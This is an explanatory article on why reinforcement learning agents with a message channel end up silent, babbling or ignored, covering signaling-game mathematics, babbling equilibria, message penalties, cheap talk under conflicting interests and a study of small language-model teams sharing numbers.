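# Why reinforcement learning agents fall silent, and how such failures are detected in trained agents

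## Games with a message channel and the ways communication fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It chooses actions according to its policy, which is usually a neural network that turns each observation into a probability for every available action. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way side by side, and researchers often add a channel through which the agents can send each other symbols. The symbols have no meaning at first. When the agents would earn more by sharing what they know, training sometimes gives the symbols meaning, but often the agents end up sending nothing, sending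 noise or ignoring useful messages. Each of these outcomes is a degenerate strategy, a simple policy that training settles on even though another policy would better serve the designer's purpose.

### How the agents learn and what they can see

Many of these agents learn by a policy gradient method. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the network and J(θ) for the reward that the policy earns on average. The algorithm estimates the direction in which J rises fastest and shifts θ a small step that way. The direction is

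∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the reward that follows on average when the agent takes that action there. Actions with a high Q become more probable at the expense of the rest. The simplest version, REINFORCE, puts the reward from a single sampled episode in place of Q, and Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe it as by far the most popular approach in research on emergent communication. An algorithm of this kind learns only from actions that it tries. And where small changes to the policy leave J as it was, the gradient is zero and training has no direction to follow.

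Messages are useful to an agent only if it lacks some information. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, names partial observability, where each agent may see only a small area of its environment, as a key problem that communication addresses. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. It also specifies the probability of the next state given the agents' joint action, and the probability of what each agent then observes. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The reward is shared, so every agent receives the same number for the team's result, whereas an individual reward would depend only on an agent's own result. The model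 is hard to solve because each agent's policy may use only that agent's own past observations and actions.

The value of communication depends on the rest of the game as well as on what the agents know. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each must enter a door. They score 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would score 6 on average. If the penalty is 2, rescuers who cannot talk do best by each following their own signal, for an average score of 5.36. If it is 20, they do best by ignoring the signals and always entering the same door, for an average of 0. A channel that let them pool their signals would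 therefore raise their average score by 0.64 in the first version and by 6 in the second, although the signals are equally accurate in both.

### Free messages

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Most channels in this field work that way. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent chooses an environment action, which affects the world, and a communication action, which the other agents observe but which has no direct effect on the world or the reward.

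A message that has no direct effect on reward can still matter, but only by changing what the receiver knows before it acts. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, during training, the sender gets a learning signal about its messages only through the receiver's behaviour. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender gets the same reward whatever it sends.

### The two-state game

The smallest game with these properties goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calls it the atomic 2-game. The world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends message 1 or message 2. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and takes act 1 or act 2. Both players earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

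Four probabilities fully describe how the sender and receiver can behave. The sender uses message 1 with probability p in state 1 and q in state 2. The receiver takes act 1 with probability x after message 1 and y after message 2.

In state 1 the pair succeeds when the receiver takes act 1, which happens with probability px + (1−p)y. In state 2 it succeeds when the receiver does not take act 1, which happens with probability 1 − qx − (1−q)y. Each state comes up half the time, so the expected reward is

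J = ½[px + (1−p)y] + ½[1 − qx − (1−q)y] = ½[1 + (p−q)(x−y)].

The difference p−q measures how much the sender's messages depend on the state, and x−y measures how much the receiver's acts depend on the message. Lowe and colleagues named these two properties positive signalling and positive listening. In this game, the sender shows positive signalling if p and q differ, and the receiver shows positive listening if x and y differ.

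Since the two differences multiply, if either is zero, the other has no effect. If p = q, the messages are uninformative and J is ½ whatever the receiver does. If x = y, the receiver is unresponsive and J is ½ whatever the sender does. The receiver would also get ½ by guessing with no channel. Small differences on both sides raise J very little. With p and x at 0.6 and q and y at 0.4, each difference is a fifth of its maximum, but J is only 0.52, a twenty-fifth of the possible gain over guessing. This flatness near the uninformative point may be one reason agents fail to learn to communicate.

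J reaches 1 only when both differences are 1 or both are −1. Message 1 stands for state 1 in the first case and state 2 in the second, and nothing in the game favours either code. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore end with opposite codes. If the sender from one of these runs is paired with the receiver from the other, J is 0, which is worse than never talking.

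### The babbling equilibrium

Suppose that p = q and x = y. J stays at ½ if only the sender changes p and q, because x−y is zero, or if only the receiver changes x and y, because p−q is zero. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing alone, although together they could double their reward.

The same holds for games other than the small one. Any equilibrium of a game without a channel remains an equilibrium when a free channel is added, provided the agents send meaningless messages and ignore them, because no agent has a reason to deviate. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a run which ends with an unused channel has converged correctly, but to a poor equilibrium, and that the remedy is a way to select among equilibria rather than a better optimiser.

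That conclusion goes a little fast, I think one can say, only if it means that the equilibrium explains the outcome.

Learning will not necessarily end in a bad equilibrium just because one exists. The players have little reason to keep babbling, since either could change strategy alone without gaining or losing anything.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) describes a case in which learning does escape uninformative communication. The sender is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the receiver always makes the best reply to the sender's current policy. When the two want the same thing, any stable outcome of the learning is informative, even if the sender starts from a wholly uninformative policy. In the paper's baseline, the pair achieves at least 98 per cent of the gain possible from full disclosure. Such a receiver helps because, in the two-state game,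 it makes the expected reward ½(1 + |p−q|), so the reward rises as soon as the sender's messages depend even slightly on the state. But this receiver knows the sender's policy at every step, and two agents that learn side by side lack that knowledge.

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives an example of how such a pair can slide into babbling. A sender privately receives one of two messages and then picks an action worth 4, 3 or 0 points. The receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a right guess earns a bonus ζ. Communicating can mean giving up points, because the action is the only signal. Suppose the sender first learns to take the 4 points every time. Its action now reveals nothing, so the receiver has no reason to attend to it, and the sender then has no reason to vary it. The pair earns 4 + ζ/2 on average. Using the 4-point action for one message and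 the 3-point action for the other would earn 3.5 + ζ on average, which beats babbling only if ζ is greater than 1.

### Five cases

The formula distinguishes five situations that may be hard to tell apart from a quick look at the channel. In the rows for silence and informative silence, message 2 is a blank, so an agent that "sends" it says nothing.

| Case | Sender (p, q) | Receiver (x, y) | J | Can one side gain by changing alone? |
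|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ | No |
| Babbling | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½ | No |
| Informative messages, ignored | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ | Yes, the receiver |
| Working code | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | No |
| Informative silence | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | No |

An agent is silent if it sends no message or sends the same message whatever it has observed. It babbles if its messages vary but carry no information about what it has observed. The two are equivalent to the receiver because, in Freeborn's terms, both convey zero bits about the state, whereas a working code conveys one bit per message. Silence is a trap only if the receiver would also ignore any message it received. If x were 1 and y were 0, a silent sender could raise J from ½ to 1 by starting to send a message in state 1.

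In the two-state game, agents earn no more from informative messages that the receiver ignores than from silence. The receiver could double the reward by starting to listen, so this is not an equilibrium, and a run that stays there needs another explanation. Lowe and colleagues found one in a different game. They trained pairs of agents on payoff tables that changed at random every round, and the messages came to predict the sender's own next action. Their index of this link was 0.202 for tables with two actions per player. When they trained agents with every delivered message replaced by a random one, so that no message could influence anybody, the index was 0.198. The link was a by-product of the network's design, which computed messages and actions from the same internal layers. With separate networks, the index fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to listen because both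 players could see both payoff tables, whereas the receiver in the two-state game has only the message to go on.

Informative silence has the same probabilities and reward as the working code, but uses half the messages. The saving can be larger when one state is more common than the other. If state 1 is a fire that breaks out in one episode out of a hundred, the sender can send a message only in that episode, and the receiver still always knows the state. Engineers also design agents to use silence this way. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes a method named TMC in which an agent withholds a message that resembles its recent ones, while the receivers keep earlier messages in a buffer, so that no message means "as before".

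A low message count is not in itself a failure, and distinguishing a channel that has failed from one that is used sparingly requires measuring both the sender and the receiver. Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) report in *Over-communicate no more* that agents in one-step tasks tend to over-communicate. Agents became more concise when they had to give up an action in the world to send a message, and this did not hinder the emergence of a code. A penalty on each message also reduced communication, but it did hinder the code's emergence.

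Messages can also carry little information because the task requires little. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), the receiver must produce an answer from the sender's message and its own input. After successful training, the messages carried close to the minimum information the task required, even when the sender knew far more. When the receiver's own input already determines the answer, that minimum is zero, so a constant message is not a sign of failure.

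### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why training ends in silence, babbling or ignored messages. First, the rewards may favour silence because messages are penalised, help a rival or give the receiver no information it needs. In that case, the silent agents have found the best policy for their game. Second, the agents may fail to learn a shared code that would increase their rewards. Sending meaningful messages helps only if the receiver uses them, and listening helps only if the messages are meaningful, so both agents must change together (the joint exploration problem). Third, the training objective, which is the quantity the algorithm actually maximises, may favour passive agents even when the reward does not.

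The two-state game rules out the first of these because sending messages carries no penalty, the players share a goal, and using a code doubles their reward. Agents that fall silent in this game have either failed to learn or learned from an objective that differs from the reward.

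## The view that the rewards make silence the best policy

The sender has no reason to stay silent in the two-state game, but it does in many other games. A message may use up time or energy, help a competitor, or benefit only the receiver.

### A price on each message

Suppose that message 2 in the two-state game is silence, which is free, and that both players lose c whenever the sender uses message 1. With p, q, x and y as before, the expected reward is

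J = ½[1 + (p−q)(x−y)] − ½c(p+q).

In state 1 the pair needs act 1, which the receiver takes with probability x after message 1 and y after silence. Speaking earns x − c and silence earns y, so speaking is better only if x − y exceeds c. In state 2 the pair needs act 2, and speaking is better only if y − x exceeds c. If the receiver responds so weakly to the message that x and y differ by less than c, the sender does best to stay silent in both states.

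When messages carry no penalty, chance variation can move the sender out of babbling even if the receiver is ignoring its messages. With a penalty c and a receiver that ignores messages (x = y), the sender earns ½ − ½c(p+q), so each message lowers its reward and training pushes p and q to zero. The receiver then gets no examples from which to learn what message 1 means.

The pair may lose a lot of reward this way. A working code earns 1 − c/2, because the sender incurs the message penalty c in half of the episodes, while silence earns ½. At c = 0.3, the code earns 0.85 and silence earns 0.5. But if training has so far brought x only to 0.6 and y only to 0.4, the sender's best reply is silence, because the difference of 0.2 is smaller than the penalty. Silence is the best policy for the pair only if c exceeds 1, the reward for a correct act.

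Making state 1 rare doesn't change this threshold, but it reduces the gain from crossing it. In the example of the one-in-a-hundred fire, silence earns 0.99 and the code earns 0.997, with the same penalty of 0.3 per message.

The maze experiments of Kalinowska and colleagues help to tell whether a penalty on messages makes silence best for the pair or only best with an untrained listener. A speaker sees the whole maze and sends one of five symbols at every step to a listener that has to walk to a goal, and both receive a reward of 1 if the listener arrives within 100 steps. One symbol counts as silence and carries no penalty, while each of the others carries a fixed penalty for the speaker of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the experiment. The shortest route takes nine steps, so a pair that used it and sent a message at every step would lose at most 0.9 and still score higher than a pair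 that never arrived. Yet very few of the pairs without memory learned to reach the goal reliably. Their speakers sent few messages early in training, which left the listeners little to learn from.

The researchers then started with no penalty on messages and raised the penalty in stages, each time a pair had reached a set success rate or had spent long enough at the current stage. These pairs learned about as reliably as pairs that were never penalized, and they sent only slightly fewer messages even as the penalty grew. So a better policy than silence existed under the penalty, but the penalty had stopped the earlier pairs from finding it.

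A third version put the penalty on the listener, which had to stand still for a step to request a message. In one maze where two requests per episode were enough, the listener made 2.06 on average. This penalty did not harm learning, probably because a lost step only delays the reward for arriving. A pair that does not yet arrive at all loses no reward by making requests.

### Four agents with a number each

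The most detailed recent case for the reward explanation comes from a study of teams of language models. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a private whole number between 1 and 99, written out in English. The team succeeded if at least one agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. Each agent was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters). An agent could send text to one teammate or to all of them, but had to call a separate tool to read incoming messages. The agents had no set roles and did not take turns. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the difficulty lay in sharing them. Without communication, an agent would have to guess the other three.

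In the main condition all four agents earned the same team reward,

R = S · (1 − λ · min(1, T/(N·L))).

S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise. T is the total number of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) that the team generated, N is the number of agents, L is each agent's token allowance, and λ is 0.25. A successful team therefore loses up to a quarter of its reward for verbosity, and a failed team gets 0 however much it wrote.

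Penalizing failed teams as well would have encouraged them to give up early. Before training had much effect, about 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt were penalized, a team that used half of its allowance would have an expected reward of 0.03 − 0.125, or about −0.095, so it would do better to stop at once and take 0. Under the actual rule, which penalizes only successful teams, its expected reward is 0.03 × 0.875, or about 0.026, so trying is better than stopping. The fixed penalty in the maze also discouraged trying, because the speaker was penalized for its messages whether or not the listener arrived.

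Jha and colleagues compared this shared-reward condition with two others that used the same model, the same tools and the same number of attempts. Under individual reward, an agent was rewarded only if its own list was correct. In the imitation condition, the researchers trained the model to reproduce everything that successful teams had written. They tested each version on 32 new problems, with six attempts at each. The shared-reward teams succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts, the imitators in 35 per cent and the individual-reward teams in 13 per cent.

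| Measure | At the start | Shared reward, late in training | Individual reward, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new problems | 1.6% | 93% | 13% |
| Agents that read before they first send | 20% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Messages that agents send on their first turn | 50% | 95% | 28% |
| Failed teams with an agent that never sent | 53% | 13% | 74% |

With a shared reward, nearly every agent learned to broadcast its number once, straight away. With individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers first, and many never sent their own. The busiest agent on a team still sent 3.3 direct messages on average, but the quietest sent nothing in 85 per cent of teams, up from 55 per cent at the start.

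### Why it can pay to let the others talk

Jha and colleagues compare the situation to a public goods game, in which everybody gains if all contribute but each player gains by letting the others contribute. As an invented example, suppose that an agent with all four numbers submits a correct list 90 per cent of the time, that an agent missing any of them never does, and that sending one's own number reduces the reward for a correct list by 2 per cent. Under individual reward, an agent's expected rewards are then as follows.

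| Do the other three agents all send? | This agent sends | This agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

Silence is never worse for the agent and sometimes better. But if all four agents stay silent, each earns 0 instead of the 0.88 it could have earned. A shared reward changes this incentive because each agent also benefits from a teammate's correct list. One silent agent might still do no harm, since it would have all four numbers and could answer for the team. If a second agent also went silent, nobody would have the full set, and that agent would lose the whole reward.

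The invented 2 per cent is far higher than the penalty in the real experiment. Four agents could use roughly 33,000 tokens between them, and a 20-token message lowers a successful reward by about 0.00015. But individual reward took away the sender's benefit from speaking, so even a penalty this small is enough to make silence the better policy.

In the training records from late in the individual-reward run, agents that sent messages were correct 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for agents that never sent any. Teams with a silent member succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problems. The gap in accuracy between silent and sending agents is a correlation, and silence need not have helped the silent agents find the answer. When an agent withholds its number, it is the only one on its team that can hold all four, so some of the gap must come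 from what its teammates lost. That loss could still reinforce silence, because training scored each agent relative to the others that attempted the same problem.

### Silence that nobody planned

These agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the researchers found almost no signs in it that an agent kept quiet on purpose. Under individual reward, the agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in about 1 per cent of their turns, but planned to send their number in 47 per cent.

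Many of the silent agents seem to have been sidetracked by incoming messages. The software generated text in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, and if a message arrived during a block, it inserted a notification at the end of that block. Early in training, an agent's first stretch of reasoning was typically 700 to 880 words long, or about one block, so a notification often reached the agent before it had sent anything. The agent then read the message and dealt with its inbox in later turns. Five updates into training, 37 to 42 per cent of agents interrupted by a notification on their first turn never sent a message, compared with 11 to 13 per cent of the others. Near the end of the individual-reward run, the figures were 54 and 16 per cent.

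Training with shared reward removed this weakness. The typical first stretch of reasoning shrank to 65 words, and the agents sent their numbers before any notification could arrive. Individual reward didn't correct the habit, because the loss fell on the agent's teammates.

An agent's reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to why it behaves as it does. Training makes whatever text came before a reward more probable. If reading and waiting come before correct answers more often than sending does, they become more frequent, whether or not the model writes about rewards. Jha and colleagues used the same prompt in all conditions, telling the agents that they shared one reward and would get no bonus for being individually correct. The agents trained on individual rewards still drifted towards silence, although the prompt described a game in which silence made no sense. The 1 per cent figure is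 rough because the researchers counted themes by matching word patterns, which can miss a thought in unusual wording.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. Jha and colleagues studied two tasks with small models and trained each condition only once. The six repetitions on new problems show how reliably the trained agents perform, but another training run with a different random seed might have produced a different result. The 80-point gap is unlikely to disappear entirely, but a single run cannot show how often individual reward leads to silence.

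Results on the second task suggest that individual reward does not always have this effect. Four agents, copies of a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, searched identical mazes for an exit and could tell each other which branches they had tried. They succeeded in about 91 per cent of attempts with individual rewards and 90 per cent with a shared reward, compared with 70 per cent for shared-reward teams that could not talk. The researchers' explanation is that any agent can reach the exit alone, so a teammate's report helps an agent earn its own reward.

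That is a better explanation of why agents would read reports than of why they would send them. An attempt ended as soon as one agent reached the exit, and under individual reward only that agent earned anything, so sending a helpful report could let another agent win the reward instead. Announcing a branch may still have helped the sender by keeping others out of it. Unlike the number-sharing agents, these agents had also trained beforehand on scripted examples full of messages, so their messages may have been partly a habit that the reward gave them no reason to drop.

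### When sender and receiver want different things

The number-sharing agents were rewarded individually, so they had little to gain from helping each other. In other games, the sender is worse off if the receiver learns the truth. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this situation in 1982. A sender sees a number θ between 0 and 1 and sends a message without penalty. The receiver then chooses an act a, also between 0 and 1. The receiver earns −(a−θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The sender earns −(a−θ−b)², so it wants a to exceed θ by b, the bias.

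Exact reports cannot last in this game. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add b to every report, and the receiver would learn to discount what it heard. Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the sender only distinguishes "low" from "high", with the dividing line at t. The receiver's best acts are the midpoints of the two ranges, t/2 and (1+t)/2. At the line itself the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so its favourite act, t + b, must lie halfway between those midpoints. This gives

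t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. As the bias grows, "low" covers a smaller range, until at b = ¼ it covers nothing. Babbling is an equilibrium at any bias, but informative equilibria exist only when b is below ¼.

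Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested which of these equilibria simple learners reach. Their sender and receiver each kept a table of estimated rewards, usually took the action with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. θ could take six values, the sender had six messages, and the receiver had eleven acts. In this version, babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is above 0.3. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

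The learners transmitted substantial information at every level of bias where an informative equilibrium existed, though less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the best equilibrium or the second best. Below 0.1, they often transmitted less than the best equilibrium allowed, and they reached the perfectly informative equilibrium only when the bias was almost zero. Learners that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium. Although the learners could have settled on babbling at any level of bias, a moderate conflict of interest made the sender's messages vaguer without silencing it.

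*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes two neural network agents that divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, each with its own hidden values for the items. The agents took turns proposing a split and could also send non-binding strings of symbols. When the symbols were the only channel and each agent earned only the value of its own share, the strings consisted mostly of one repeated symbol. The pair obtained 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77 per cent without any channel. When both agents earned the sum of the two shares, they obtained 99 per cent with the symbols and 95 per cent without.

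*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the usual explanation that senders with their own interests may share only what benefits them, so receivers lose their reason to listen. Cao and colleagues likewise see their result as what Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts once interests diverge by a finite amount. But the theory rules out informative messages only above a certain level of conflict, and nobody has established that the negotiation game is above it. Both agents could gain from a good trade, and self-interested agents did learn to compromise when they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. The nonbinding message channel may therefore still have been useful, even if conflict made it harder to learn to use.

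Language models face less of this difficulty because they already share a language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models had to claim items from a limited supply. In the most competitive condition, free conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent, and the proportion of rounds in which they stayed within the supply from 21.8 to 69.5 per cent. Talking helped these agents even though they had competing interests and could not make binding promises. The negotiating networks therefore probably fell silent partly because they lacked a shared code, as well as because their interests conflicted.

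### Prey that learns to keep quiet

In an older experiment, agents learned to stay silent for good strategic reasons. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) presents IC3Net, a network in which each agent trains on its own reward and can pass its internal state to the others. At each step, the agent chooses whether to do so through a gate, a yes-or-no action that it learns by reinforcement.

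The researchers tested the gate in a game where predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that cannot move. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it finds the prey, then earns 0.05 per step while it is alone there. If a second predator arrives, each earns 0.025 per step in the competitive version of the game and 0.10 in the cooperative version. Attracting another predator therefore halves a predator's reward in the competitive version and doubles it in the cooperative one. The prey, which also has a gate and trains alongside the predators, earns 0.05 per step until a predator catches it and nothing afterwards.

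The learned gating matched these incentives. Cooperating predators kept their gates open almost all the time. Competing predators communicated rarely, mostly while they were still searching, and stopped once they had reached the prey. The prey learned silence in every version, but more slowly in the cooperative one. Singh and colleagues attribute the delay to the network that the prey shared with the predators, since training was pushing the predators towards constant communication. Silence was a good strategy for the prey in this game because any message would have helped the predators find it.

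IC3Net also did well when its agents had good reason to cooperate. In a task where cars that could not see one another had to cross a junction, the researchers fixed the gate open and still gave each car its own reward. The cars succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts at medium difficulty. A comparable network without the gate, whose agents all received the average reward, succeeded in 54 per cent. Individual rewards need not discourage communication when the sender gains from being understood, as a car does when others avoid hitting it.

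### Silence when talk is free and the reward is shared

Agents also fall silent when none of these incentives exists. Early in training, about half of the shared-reward teams in the number task had a member that never sent its number, although the prompt encouraged sharing and sending a message had almost no downside. In the second half of training, 8 per cent still had such a member. Those teams succeeded 26 percentage points less often than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problems. The reward clearly favoured speaking, so it cannot explain those agents' silence.

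The number-sharing agents started with a language, so when one sent "forty-two", its teammates could use the number immediately. Networks that start without a language cannot do this, and a sender cannot learn from a shared reward how to improve its messages while its listener does not respond to them. When agents share a reward and messages carry no penalty, silence must be explained by how the agents learn, except in tasks where physical contact already conveys the information.

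## The view that learning fails to find a shared code

In the two-state game, the reward favours a code, so when agents fall silent, the obvious explanation is that learning failed to find one. The strongest form of this view holds that the joint exploration problem prevents agents from reaching the better policy, because an agent that tries its half of a code alone sees no improvement and so has no reason to keep it.

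Perfect codes quickly become rarer as the number of states, messages and acts grows. With two of each, the sender has four fixed rules to choose from and so does the receiver, and 2 of the 16 possible pairs are perfect codes. With four of each, only 24 of 65,536 pairs are perfect, or about one in 2,700. Learners don't have to find a whole code at once, though, because a partly correct code earns part of the reward. Their success depends on whether small improvements can lead from babbling to a code.

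### Babbling as a saddle point

In the two-state game, J = ½[1 + (p−q)(x−y)]. The slopes of J with respect to the four probabilities are

∂J/∂p = ½(x−y), ∂J/∂q = −½(x−y), ∂J/∂x = ½(p−q), ∂J/∂y = −½(p−q).

All four derivatives are zero when p = q and x = y, but this point is a saddle, meaning that it is a low point along one line and a high point along another. With u = p − q and v = x − y, J = ½(1 + uv). J therefore rises if u and v both become slightly positive or both slightly negative, and falls if they take opposite signs.

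With very small steps, gradient ascent changes u at a rate equal to v, and v at a rate equal to u. The sum u + v therefore grows exponentially, while the difference u − v shrinks. If u and v both start at 0.01, they reach 1 after about 4.6 units of training time. Halfway through, they have grown tenfold, but the reward J has risen only from 0.50005 to 0.505, so the learning curve looks flat for much of the run and then climbs steeply. Starting ten times closer to babbling adds only 2.3 units.

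Silence is harder to leave than babbling. A network usually sets p through an unbounded score, and a small change in the score changes p in proportion to p(1−p). The same factor also scales the gradient that updates the score, so it slows learning twice. A sender that uses message 1 only 1 per cent of the time therefore learns about 640 times more slowly than one that uses it half the time, even if the receiver responds equally well to both.

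Very simple learners can escape babbling. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse a pair that learns by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with a ball for each act. Each player draws at random from the relevant urn. If the act matches the state, both players return their balls and add another of the same kind, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) had already proved that such a pair eventually develops a perfect code when there are two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. The proof does not limit how long this takes, but it means that the joint exploration problem cannot by itself explain permanent silence in the two-state game.

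### When one state is more common

One such thing is an uneven mix of states. Suppose that state 1 now occurs 80 per cent of the time. The expected reward becomes

J = 0.8[px + (1−p)y] + 0.2[1 − qx − (1−q)y].

A receiver that ignores the messages can earn 0.8 by always taking act 1, while a working code still earns 1. After message 1, act 2 is better only if 0.2q is greater than 0.8p, so q/p must exceed 4. After message 2, act 2 is better only if (1−q)/(1−p) exceeds 4. If neither ratio exceeds 4, the receiver is right to ignore the messages even if they carry information. For example, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, message 1 is 3.5 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. But state 1 is so common that it still has a 53 per cent probability after message 1, so act 1 remains the better choice.

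This turns the single saddle point into a plateau. If all four probabilities start at ½, the slopes for x and y are both 0.3, and those for p and q are zero. The receiver learns to take act 1 every time before the sender has learned anything. From then on x equals y, and the sender earns the same whatever it sends. Small joint deviations no longer help either, because the messages would still be too weak to justify a different act. The plateau includes every sender policy for which neither ratio exceeds 4, which is three quarters of all possible values of p and q. For the fire that breaks out in one episode in a hundred, the threshold is 99 instead of 4, and the plateau covers about 99 per cent of the sender's policies.

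A silent sender could in principle leave this plateau by sending very few messages. If it sent message 1 occasionally in state 2 and never in state 1, the message would identify state 2 with certainty. But an agent that explores at random sends message 1 about equally often in both states, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from it.

Nothing holds the sender to a particular spot on the plateau, and chance variation might in time carry it past the threshold. A common addition to the training objective removes this way out. To keep agents exploring, many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing at random. For the sender's two messages it is

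β[0.8h(p) + 0.2h(q)], where h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p),

and β sets the weight of the bonus. The function h is highest at ½. While the receiver ignores the messages, J doesn't depend on p or q, so the bonus alone decides where they go. It pulls both to ½, deep inside the plateau, however small β is. A device for encouraging exploration thus keeps the sender babbling.

When the states are equally common, the bonus does much less harm. If both agents receive it, they still move away from babbling exponentially, but at a rate of 1 − 2β instead of 1. The bonus prevents this only when β reaches ½, half the reward for a correct act.

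### Codes that merge some of the states

Learning can also stop partway. Hu and colleagues prove that in larger games, the success rate of their urn learners rises on average and settles, but not always at the maximum. With positive probability, the learners end in partial pooling, where the sender uses one message for several states.

In a game with three equally likely states and three messages, a sender might use message A in states 1 and 2, and either B or C in state 3. The receiver answers B and C correctly every time and A correctly half the time, so the pair succeeds in two thirds of the rounds. One message is redundant, and the code would be perfect if both agents used it for state 2. But neither agent can do better by changing alone. If the sender tries C in state 2, the receiver responds as if the state were 3 and the round fails, whereas A sometimes works. The receiver has no reason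 to change its answer to C, because the sender has only used C in state 3.

Huttegger (2007) and Pawlowitsch (2008) found that partial codes can also persist in models of evolving populations, where successful strategies spread by reproduction. This suggests that the trap doesn't depend on the details of the urn rule.

The theorem by Hu and colleagues also limits what this view can explain. In their games, learning cannot settle on total babbling, so pairs that learn this way end with a code that is at worst incomplete. But the proof assumes that all states are equally likely, so it does not cover the 80:20 game.

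### Why the safe act looks best

The urn learners earn either something or nothing. Many tasks have worse outcomes than nothing, and an agent that experiments beside an untrained partner will meet them often. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrate the effect with the climbing game. It has no message channel. Two agents each choose one of three acts at the same moment, and both receive the payoff in the table. (The names of the acts are added here.)

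| | B plays bold | B plays medium | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays bold | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays medium | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays safe | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But if B is still choosing at random, A earns an average of −6.33 from bold, −7.67 from medium and 3.67 from safe. If A is choosing at random, B earns an average of −6.33 from bold, −5.67 from medium and 1.67 from safe. Both agents therefore learn to play safe, although the bold pair is worth more than twice as much as the safe pair.

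Claus and Boutilier trained agents by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each act earns and increasingly picks the highest. The agents started with both playing safe, worth 5. Then B found that medium earned 6 against a partner that played safe, and A found that medium earned 7 against a partner that played medium. They stayed with both playing medium. To move to both playing bold, one of them would have to switch first and lose 30 points at each attempt. If B plays only bold or medium, bold is A's best act only when B already chooses it more than about 77 per cent of the time.

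Agents that could see each other's actions, and so learned the value of every pair of actions, did little better. They knew that the bold pair was worth 11, but they chose actions by what each would earn given what the partner usually did. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if they reduce exploration suitably over time, but that equilibrium may not be the best one.

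Researchers use the term "relative overgeneralization" for this underrating of an act that needs a coordinated partner, and it can occur without a penalty. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version in which each of n agents has three acts. The team earns n if all choose the first act, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if none does. If an agent's teammates choose at random, the first act earns as much on average as either of the others in a team of two. Each of the other acts earns twice as much as the first in a team of three, and sixteen times as much in a team of six.

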